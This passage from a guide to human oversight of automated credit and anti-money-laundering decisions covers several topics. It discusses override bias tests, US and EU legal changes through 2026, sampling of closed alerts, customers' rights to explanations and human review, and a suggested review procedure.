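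Repayment can also suggest whether reviewers held men and women to different standards. If 9 of the 72 women and 3 of the 48 men default, the rates are 12.5 and 6.3 percent, which might mean that reviewers demanded more of the men. With so few defaults, the difference could easily be chance. Even a large difference could mislead, because reviewers might apply the same standard to both groups and still approve more very safe applicants from one of them.

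A lender that makes many comparisons will get false alarms. If it tests 20 combinations of group and product every quarter, about one will cross the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Small samples can also hide unequal treatment. With 200 applicants in each group instead of 2,000, the same rates would mean about seven approvals against five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The lender should run the same tests on its 300 high-side overrides, where unequal treatment means refusing people who met the cut-off.

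### Where US law on unequal effects stands

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact. A lender causes disparate impact when a neutral rule it can't justify disproportionately harms one group. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact through an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the CFPB removed that test from the regulation and added a sentence rejecting it. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

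The CFPB's main argument is that the text of the credit act does not refer to effects. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and home loans, partly because that law does refer to effects, by covering actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report expressly told courts and agencies that they could look at effects under the credit act. Two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

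Overrides still carry more legal risk under federal law than scores do. In its commentary on the new rule, the CFPB kept a warning that disparate treatment could occur when a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion. If reviewers approved 72 women and 48 men because they gave women the benefit of the doubt, that is still illegal. If the gap arose because the lender accepts only bank statements as proof of rent, and fewer of the men had them, it would be disparate impact, which in the CFPB's view the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers. A neutral rule is still unlawful if the lender deliberately uses it as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

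Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that a statistical gap alone doesn't prove disparate treatment, and the agency left that to the courts. It also declined to give guidance on proxy analysis, in which a lender that doesn't know its applicants' race estimates it from other information. A lender that runs the z-test therefore won't know how a court would treat the result.

Federal enforcement of disparate impact claims has largely stopped. Venable reports that the CFPB no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August.

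Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving interpretation to the courts. The proposal was still pending in August, with no sign of a final rule by early December. Removing the regulations would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the act allows these claims. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car finance and unsecured loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026).

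State law is also unchanged, and some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Mortgage bankers have asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

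The CFPB's rule is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October. The headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* indicates that this was the second such suit, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. A lender that stopped comparing groups now would save little and would have no records to rely on if a court restored the old test or a state asked questions.

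### Sensitive data and group tests in the EU

EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, which is close to the American idea of disparate impact. EU lenders have difficulty getting the data to test for it. But a lender with a lawful basis can compare override rates by sex, age and nationality, because these are ordinary personal data under the GDPR. These tests are worth running, since the Joint Research Centre's experiment found bias by both gender and nationality.

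Under the GDPR, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data, which a lender may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A lender could get that consent through a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Estimating ethnic origin from surnames doesn't avoid the restriction, because the estimate is probably special category data as well.

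The AI Act has a narrow exception that lets firms use special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must not be enough. The firm must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It is unclear whether the exception also covers bias in the people who override these systems. A lender could argue that it does because reviewers' decisions are part of how the system works in practice, particularly if the lender uses those decisions to train its next model. A safer course is to start with sex, age and nationality, and to get the data protection authority's view before collecting anything more sensitive.

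## Controls for money-laundering, sanctions and fraud alerts

A bank that wrongly closes a money-laundering alert may never find out, because it loses no money and nobody is likely to complain. Even when the bank reports a customer, the authorities seldom tell it how the case ended. By contrast, a lender finds out that it made a bad loan when the borrower stops paying.

Alerts that deserve a report are also rare. If they make up 2 percent of the total, an analyst could close every file unread and be right 98 percent of the time. Some decisions leave no time for human review. For example, an instant euro payment has to reach the recipient within ten seconds. And because a bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them, they can't point out its mistakes.

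Fraud is a partial exception because fraud teams learn about many of their errors within days or weeks. Customers usually tell the bank once they notice that they have lost their savings or that it has wrongly blocked their card.

### Which decisions software makes and which people make

An alert can lead to four decisions, which banks automate to different degrees:

| Decision | What software commonly does | Where a person decides |
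|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Scores alerts and closes the low-risk ones | Analysts examine the rest and can reopen closed ones |
| File a suspicious activity report | Gathers the facts and drafts the text | An investigator or compliance officer decides whether to file |
| Block a payment | Holds or rejects the payment at once | An analyst later releases it or confirms the block |
| Refuse or close an account | Checks identity documents and lists, and scores the risk | Compliance staff decide the cases that rest on suspicion |

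Closing an alert has no visible effect outside the bank. When software closes low-scoring alerts automatically, a person can correct a mistake only by searching the closed alerts.

**Filing a suspicious activity report** leaves more time for judgement. Banks generally have 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if they haven't identified a suspect, according to guidance issued jointly with bank supervisors by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025), the US Treasury bureau that administers anti-money-laundering law. Banks must separately report cash transactions above $10,000, but a deposit close to that amount does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs at least a reason to suspect that the customer is trying to stay below the threshold. A café that deposits $9,600 every Monday may be taking in that much, and a system that automatically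 reported every such deposit would report many honest businesses.

FinCEN also said that banks need not document a decision not to file. If they choose to, a short statement is enough in most cases. For the bakery that received 18,000 from abroad, one sentence would be enough, such as "Invoices show sale of old oven and purchase of new one." Banks should still write that sentence for whoever checks the closed alert later.

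A bank often has to block a payment before anyone can look at it. Staff can set the rules in advance and review held payments afterwards, but the bank needs enough staff to do this. If the system holds 500 payments on a Friday evening and two analysts can each clear 12 an hour, the last customer waits almost 21 hours. The analysts should start with payments where delay does most harm, such as wages or the purchase of a house. A bank might let some low-value fraud holds expire if nobody reviews them in time, but a possible sanctions match has to stay on hold until a person reviews it.

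For instant euro payments, EU law requires banks to check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of checking each payment against those lists. This lets an analyst examine a possible match while no payment is waiting.

Refusing or closing an account can leave someone unable to receive a salary or pay rent. Unlike with an instant payment, the bank rarely has to decide within seconds, so it usually has time to check the facts with the customer first.

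FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) clarifies that a US bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction with a customer, ask where money came from, and say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. This holds even if the customer could guess from the facts that the bank has filed one. Staff who are afraid of revealing a report may avoid asking questions that the rules allow. The bank supervisors and FinCEN issued the statement after commenters asked for clarification, and it did not change the law.

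### What a random check of closed alerts can find

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 20,000 alerts a month, and 400 of them deserve a report. Software closes 12,000 alerts and sends the rest to analysts:

| | Alerts | Deserve a report |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by software | 12,000 | 12 |
| Sent to analysts | 8,000 | 388 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 |

The software closed 12,000 alerts, 99.9 percent of them correctly, and it escalates 97 percent of the cases that matter. The bank knows how many alerts the software closed, but it doesn't know either percentage.

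To look for mistakes, the bank checks a random sample of 300 closed alerts. Each of the 12 wrongly closed alerts has a 2.5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the bank finds none of them is about 74 percent (0.975^12). The chance of finding none in three samples in a row is about 40 percent.

If the software had wrongly closed 120 alerts instead of 12, a check of 300 would have found at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If the bank finds none, it can therefore be fairly confident that the software made fewer than about 120 mistakes, but not that it made none.

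The bank would need to check about 3,000 of the 12,000 alerts the software closed to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12 closed by mistake. A common shortcut gives this figure by dividing three by the error rate, here one in a thousand. The exact number is about 2,650, because the bank never checks the same alert twice. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 750 hours a month, a quarter of the time the software saved, and would find only three of the 12 mistakes on average.

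The bank can also combine smaller monthly samples. If it checks 300 alerts a month and the software keeps making 12 mistakes a month, the bank has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake within ten months. But the software and the criminals' methods may change in that time, and the cases missed in the first month will be ten months old.

### Checking where mistakes are more likely

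Targeted sampling means checking more of the alerts that are most likely to be wrong. These might be alerts that scored just below the level for escalation, have missing data, or involve new accounts or customers the bank has reported before. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 closed alerts fall into these groups and contain eight of the 12 mistakes. If the bank checks 200 of the 600, it has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, with less work than the random check of 300.

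The other four mistakes are spread among 11,400 alerts that the bank had no reason to suspect. If it uses its remaining 100 checks on a random sample of those alerts, it has about a 3 or 4 percent chance each month of finding one. The random checks are still worth keeping because only they could reveal a kind of mistake nobody expected.

The bank must report the two samples separately. If three of the 200 targeted alerts turn out to be mistakes, the error rate in that sample is 1.5 percent. A manager who applied that rate to all 12,000 closed alerts would expect 180 mistakes instead of 12.

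The bank can also take 100 past alerts that led to reports, run them through the software and count how many it would have closed. If the software misses 3 percent of such cases, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will close at least one of the 100. This test takes far less work than 3,000 random checks because every file in it is already known to deserve a report.

The test must use cases that were not used to train the software. These cases cover only the kinds of laundering that analysts recognised in the past, so the bank should add some invented cases based on newer methods, as in the tests with planted errors for loan reviewers.

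Analysts' decisions need the same checks. If analysts wrongly close 5 percent of the 388 cases that reach them, they miss about 19, more than the software misses. The person checking the closed alerts should not know whether software or an analyst closed each one, since they may be more forgiving of a colleague.

When a check finds a mistake, the bank should look for others with the same cause. If the software closed an alert because the recipient's country was missing, staff can search for every closed alert with that field blank. This can uncover many of the mistakes that the sample missed.

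### The EU rule on automated decisions about customers

The AI Act's high-risk rules leave out most of these systems, but Article 76(5) of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, sets a separate rule. As adopted, the regulation applies to banks from 10 July 2027, almost five months before the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin.

The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

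- The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which covers checking who customers are and monitoring what they do.
- Certain decisions require "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities.

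The condition on human intervention covers decisions to accept or refuse a customer, to keep or end the relationship, and to increase or reduce due diligence. It also covers decisions to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who is not an ongoing customer.

Refusing or closing an account is therefore clearly covered. Closing an alert, filing a report and holding a regular customer's payment are not on the list, but an alert can lead to a decision that is. This provision would require meaningful human intervention if the bakery's score of 55 automatically put its owner under stricter checks for a year, but not if the system closed the alert at 22 and changed nothing else.

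The rule also covers decisions in the customer's favour, which could be a problem for online banks that open accounts within minutes. If a person has to take part in every decision, a bank that opens 1,000 accounts a day and spends five minutes on each needs more than ten full-time staff for this work. If a person only has to be able to step in, the bank needs far fewer. Article 76(5) does not define "meaningful" or specify when the intervention has to happen. The stricter reading fits the article's purpose better, because someone who never looks at a decision can hardly ensure that it is accurate.

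A bank could have a person decide every refusal and closure and check only a sample of the accounts that software opens. That would protect the people whom mistakes hurt most, but under the stricter reading it would still break the rule for the other accounts.

The exception for reports is also unclear. Suppose the bank reports the bakery's owner and then closes the account. It does not have to explain the report, but it may still have to explain the closure. The words "in relation to a report" suggest a narrow exception, so a bank should not assume it can refuse all explanations to anyone it has reported.

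Article 76 requires banks that use data about crimes to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, court proceedings and convictions, so reviewers should see which of these an alert is based on. An alert that reads "linked to money laundering" is too vague if its only source is an unproven claim in an old newspaper article. Article 76 also forbids banks from making commercial use of data processed under the regulation. That probably rules out using the same due diligence data to raise money-laundering alerts and to decide whom to offer a loan.

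### bunq against the Dutch central bank

A Dutch case under older law tested how far a supervisor can dictate a bank's methods. The online bank bunq used AI to check and monitor its customers. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), considered the results inadequate and instructed bunq to change its approach, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*. The Dutch technology publication Computable reported that the dispute centred on DNB's demand that bunq explicitly ask every new customer what the account was for.

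On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, accepted bunq's way of establishing the purpose of a customer relationship. But it found that bunq had failed to investigate the source of customers' funds, as Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains.

Bunq and DNB described the ruling very differently. In a message to its users, bunq (2022) called it a historic victory for modern technology. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the breaches the tribunal considered proven. These concerned source of funds, identifying the ultimate owners of customers, and extra checks on politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions. DNB acknowledged that the tribunal had found too little support for several of its other allegations.

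Both accounts are right about part of the ruling. The tribunal let bunq choose how to learn what an account was for, but still expected it to find out everything the law required. Software may be able to infer from salary, rent and grocery payments that an account is for everyday use, but those payments do not explain where a sudden €200,000 deposit came from, and someone may have to ask. A bank that relies on an automated method should be able to show, for each customer, which legal question it used the method to answer and what evidence supported the answer.

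After the ruling, bunq still had trouble with the supervisor. A Rotterdam court reduced earlier fines in August 2023, and both sides then signalled that they were willing not to appeal, according to DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V*. But DNB imposed another fine under the anti-money-laundering law in May 2025. Bunq objected, and DNB responded with a 93-page decision, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

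### The 2021 US statement and its withdrawal

For five years, US bank supervisors had a separate, non-binding statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* in 2021, and it left each bank to decide whether a monitoring system counted as a model. A simple tool that flagged every transfer above a certain amount probably did not. Either way, the agencies considered it prudent to test the filters and thresholds periodically and to have independent people validate that the system was finding suspicious activity.

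The statement also explained why these systems differ from credit models. Most of them put coverage ahead of efficiency, so a bank might accept more alerts to miss fewer cases. Banks also lack information about outcomes, such as what came of their reports, so the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accepted that testing might have to work differently. They also noted that banks may need to adjust these models quickly as criminals change their behaviour, and that smaller changes do not always require a new validation.

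The Federal Reserve and the other agencies withdrew both the statement and the general guidance on models in April 2026. The new guidance has no section on money laundering. It describes models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements, which would include many alert-scoring models, as generally riskier than others.

The guidance leaves out simple fixed rules and agentic AI, so it covers only part of the process at the bakery's bank. It probably covers the model that scored the alert at 55, but probably not the rule about money that comes in and leaves within a day. It would not cover an AI agent that read the invoices and proposed closing the alert. Any of the three could cause the bank to miss a launderer, so the bank should test the whole process from the transaction to the final decision.

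### FinCEN's rules and the proposal to change them

FinCEN's existing rules require banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible compliance officer and staff training. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rewriting these rules. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the four required parts of the proposed programme and includes no requirement that a person review each alert.

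FinCEN's proposal does not require any particular technology, because new tools may not suit smaller institutions. But FinCEN (2026) strongly encourages responsible use of new technology, including machine learning and generative AI, and says that responsible experiments will not by themselves expose a bank to more enforcement. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank uses tools, such as AI, that demonstrate that its programme works. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* quotes wording about "demonstrable outputs", so buying the software would probably not be enough without results, such as those from the bank's checks of closed alerts.

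FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, so missing 12 of 400 cases would not by itself make a programme ineffective. FinCEN might object, however, if the checks showed that most of the 12 involved new accounts and the bank kept closing those alerts as before. In a similar example, FinCEN says it would not consider a programme reasonably designed if the bank's own tests showed that a type of customer was high-risk and the bank kept treating it as low-risk.

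The proposal would also limit what auditors and examiners can criticise. Independent testers would have to use objective criteria and could not replace the bank's judgement with their own. For example, if a bank closed alerts scoring below 30, an auditor could not object merely because they would have set the threshold at 25, but could object if the bank's own risk assessment called for 25.

Once a bank had properly designed its programme, FinCEN would generally act only against "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. This would spare banks penalties over a few badly documented alerts. But alert errors are hard to see, and a systemic failure can look like a few isolated mistakes until someone samples enough closed alerts.

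FinCEN shares some of the industry's concern that model risk guidance may be too burdensome for these systems and poorly suited to them. For example, a long validation can delay an urgent change to an alert rule. But a bank that dropped validation would need another way to learn what its software misses.

FinCEN's proposed rule is not yet law. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still described FinCEN's rule as a proposal in September, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a review of the third quarter published in late October, did not list a final version. FinCEN has proposed a 12-month delay before the rule takes effect, so even a final rule issued in December 2026 would not apply until December 2027.

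Until then, the existing rules still apply to banks, and penalties can still be large. Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations of anti-money-laundering law, FinCEN's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer.

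## When a customer asks for a person or for reasons

A lender's staff review the files selected under its referral rules, but customers can sometimes require a review themselves, depending on where they live. In the EU, a declined applicant can usually ask for a person to reconsider the decision. US federal law entitles declined applicants to the reasons but gives them no general right to a human decision.

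### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024), the rule applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

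The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* sets out three situations in which a lender may still decide automatically: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law allows it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that allows automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

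If Article 22 covers a decision, adding an employee who approves everything does not change that. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

If an employee spends 20 minutes looking at a batch of 3,000 declines before releasing it, each applicant gets 0.4 seconds, so the decisions are still solely automated. The same is true if a senior credit officer sees only a score and a recommendation, without the relevant data, or if a trainee reads every document but can't change the result.

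The test applies to each decision separately. If a bank automatically declines an applicant who scores 500 but sends one who scores 628 to a reviewer who reads her file, only the first decision is solely automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not the bureau, had made the decision.

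On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, describes the test as whether the contract depends decisively on the score. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

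The Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so a lender can't defend an unlawful automated refusal by pointing out that the customer never objected.

The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender can check its own records for the same pattern. If its staff decline 970 of every 1,000 applicants with a bureau score below a certain level, it will struggle to argue that the score doesn't determine the outcome. It has a much better argument if they decline 200 of the 400 applicants in a review band.

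The SCHUFA case was about a score from an outside bureau. If a lender calculates its own score and the system refuses everyone below the cut-off, the refusal is a solely automated decision regardless of that judgment.

### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the credit information company had actually applied to her data to reach the result.

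The Court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a loan applicant, this might be "With no missed payments in the past two years, your score would have been 671 instead of 628." A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation does not meet the requirement, because most people could not follow either.

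A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The German consumer federation vzbv similarly argues in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that companies may not make blanket claims of secrecy.

In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), an authority ordered a company to explain within four weeks which personal data went into a score and which statistical principles it had used to calculate the result. The company also had to describe how much each input mattered and how the score could affect a contract, in words an average person would understand.

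Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, doubts that technical explanations help consumers much. One common method reports how much each fact contributed to the decision, for example that being 55 accounted for 40 percent of a rejection. Another reports what would have reversed the decision, such as being 50 or younger. An applicant can't act on either of these explanations. Górski argues that the lender should also have to justify the decision by showing why the fact was a legitimate reason to refuse.

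The Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't clearly go that far. Still, the explanation about age would help an applicant contest the decision, because it reveals a factor that may be unlawful. Preparing a justification also helps the bank find out, before a customer asks, whether anyone there can explain why a fact matters for repayment.

A lender can be fined for failing to explain an automated refusal adequately. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose system had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records. When the customers asked why, the company didn't give them adequate information. The authority reduced the fine because the company then cooperated and improved its processes. The fine was for the company's answers, so a lender that automates refusals should test its reply letters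 as carefully as its model.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. The current wording of Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the member states adopt the change. Even if they do, borrowers would keep the separate right described next.

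### The right to human review in consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has given borrowers a broader right than Article 22. Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) lets a consumer request human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on it. If a reviewer reads a borrower's file and score and then declines her, she can therefore still ask for a review, although Article 22 probably wouldn't help her.

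The right lets her obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

Under the European Union (2023) directive, which does not cover mortgages, a lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her so and explain her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. According to the preamble, a review does not have to end in a loan.

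The legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, thinks these safeguards may have only a limited effect. The legal text sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different reviewer, so the employee who declined the applicant could read the same score again and confirm the result. Even so, this right is the most useful one for most borrowers. Górski considers it the central provision on explaining credit scores, since Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an explanation.

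Member states had to pass laws implementing Directive (EU) 2023/2225 by 20 November 2025, and some were late. Germany published its law on 18 May 2026, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Austria's lower house voted on its law on 21 May 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Justizausschusses* (2026). The directive generally prevents countries from making its protections stricter or weaker, so a bank that lends in several member states can use largely the same review procedure in each.

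### Germany's new rules on scoring

The German law also adds a section on scoring, § 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act. Article 22 lets national law allow automated decisions, and § 37a uses that option. A lender may base a contract decision on a score alone, but the customer can contest it, state her view and have a human make the decision.

Section 37a also prohibits basing the score on health data or other special categories of data, the person's age, sex or name, data from social networks, addresses, or payments into and out of bank accounts. Whoever creates the score must tell the person on request which data and criteria they used, how they weighted the most influential ones, how informative the score is and who received it. They have one month to answer, the normal GDPR deadline, and must keep the necessary information for a year.

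A German parliamentary committee explained the section in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It suggested showing how informative a score is with a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model separates people who default from those who repay. Few applicants would learn anything from a Gini coefficient of 0.42. The committee also suggested comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population, which is much easier to understand.

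While the bill was still in draft, the industry association Bitkom (2026) argued that the SCHUFA judgment was only about scores from credit bureaus, so broader rules were unnecessary. It also warned that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention. The committee kept the ban but partly answered the fraud objection by stating that other anti-fraud measures, such as automatically comparing addresses in online shopping, fall outside the section. Bitkom's argument about credit bureaus is weakened by the fact that Article 22 already covered a lender that refused people automatically on the basis of its own score.

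Despite the ban on account data, a reviewer in Germany can apparently still look at bank statements to check an applicant's income, because the committee didn't change other legal duties to consider income. But the bank can't use her rent payments in the score, so if they show that she is reliable, a person has to take them into account.

The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year. It assumed that eight million people would ask credit bureaus for their information, that 5 percent of them would get a less than positive result, and that 5 percent of those would contest it. At 15 minutes each, the challenges would cost the companies €170,000 a year. This estimate is probably too low, because it starts from enquiries to credit bureaus and so leaves out applicants who contest a lender's own score, and because 15 minutes is short for finding the data, reconsidering the case and writing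 a reply.

### Health information in a review

The new EU rules cause a problem for reviews like that of the applicant with 628 points, which relied on her hospital letter. Under Article 18(3) of the directive, lenders may not use health data or other special categories of data to assess creditworthiness. The German civil code now contains the same ban for ordinary consumer loans, with no exception for a letter the customer offers herself.

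An EU lender should therefore change its evidence rules. To show that a one-off event caused the missed payments, the applicant can send payslips that show when her income fell and recovered. She should black out any entry for sick pay. The reviewer learns that the interruption lasted three months and is over, but not that she was ill.

US law is more flexible on this point. Lenders generally may not use medical information to decide on credit, but they may if the consumer specifically asks them to consider it because of her circumstances and they document the request.

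### The reasons US lenders must give

Under Regulation B, a US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it sends an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells her she can ask for them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. "You did not reach the required score" and "our internal standards" are insufficient. According to the CFPB's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

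The commentary also covers systems that combine a score with human judgement:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed on the score, and the lender declined her for that | The factors in the score |
| She passed on the score, and a reviewer declined her | The factors the reviewer considered, even if the score also used them |
| She scored in a middle band, and a reviewer declined her | Both the score and the reviewer's assessment |

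A high-side override therefore changes which reasons the notice must include. If a reviewer declines an applicant with 700 points because she has just lost her job, the notice must mention her employment. If the bank's software fills in the notice from the scoring model, it might instead list a short credit history and several recent credit enquiries, which were her weakest factors but had nothing to do with the refusal. She might then spend a year building up her credit history, even though she needed a new job to be approved.

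To prevent this, the reviewer's reason code has to reach the program that writes the letter. The code for loss of income could insert the phrase "loss of employment" and leave out the score-based reasons. In the middle band, the letter has to give both sets of reasons. A code such as "management discretion" produces no usable reason, so a vague override policy can lead to an unlawful notice.

The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on refusals that involve complex algorithms. According to Consumer Reports' *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use* (2025), the agency's position is that reasons must be specific and accurate, and that a lender should not use a "black box" model that can't supply them. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but whatever weight its circulars still carry, Regulation B requires specific reasons and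 makes no exception for complicated models.

If the refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, disclose any credit score it used and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If she disputes something, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. For an applicant whose report is missing a card limit, the right to dispute may be more useful than the reasons for the refusal, since it can get the error corrected for later lenders too.

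### State rules that mention human review

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, including lending. Under the law as passed, a lender that used AI to refuse someone credit would have to give the applicant the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Consumer Reports recommended the right of appeal as a model for other states.

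Colorado's 2024 text treated a bank as compliant if its supervisor already examined it under rules or guidance on these systems that were at least as strict and required regular checks for discrimination. The non-binding federal model guidance of April 2026 would be a weak basis for that exemption. Colorado's legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 and then began considering a replacement, so a lender should check which version is in force before designing an appeals process around the 2024 text.

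California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those on loans, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European authorities' test.

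Consumers in California will generally be able to opt out of such decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

Most bank customers will not benefit from the California rules, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act protects the privacy of customers who take out loans for personal, family or household purposes. A lender may therefore have to offer an appeal to a sole trader who borrows to buy a van for work, but not if she borrows to buy a family car.

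### A procedure for reviews on request

A bank can meet these different duties with one procedure. The periods below are only a suggestion, counted in working days from the customer's request:

| Step | What the bank does | By day |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Logs the request and saves the file as the system saw it | 1 |
| Reasons | Sends the main reasons and the data behind them, and asks for anything missing | 3 |
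| New evidence | Gives the customer time to reply | 13 |
| Fresh review | Passes the file to someone who had no part in the first decision | 17 |
| Decision and reply | Confirms or changes the result and explains why | 20 |

Without public holidays, 20 working days are four weeks, which fits within the GDPR's one-month limit. The GDPR allows up to two more months for complex requests, but the bank must tell the customer about the delay within the first month.

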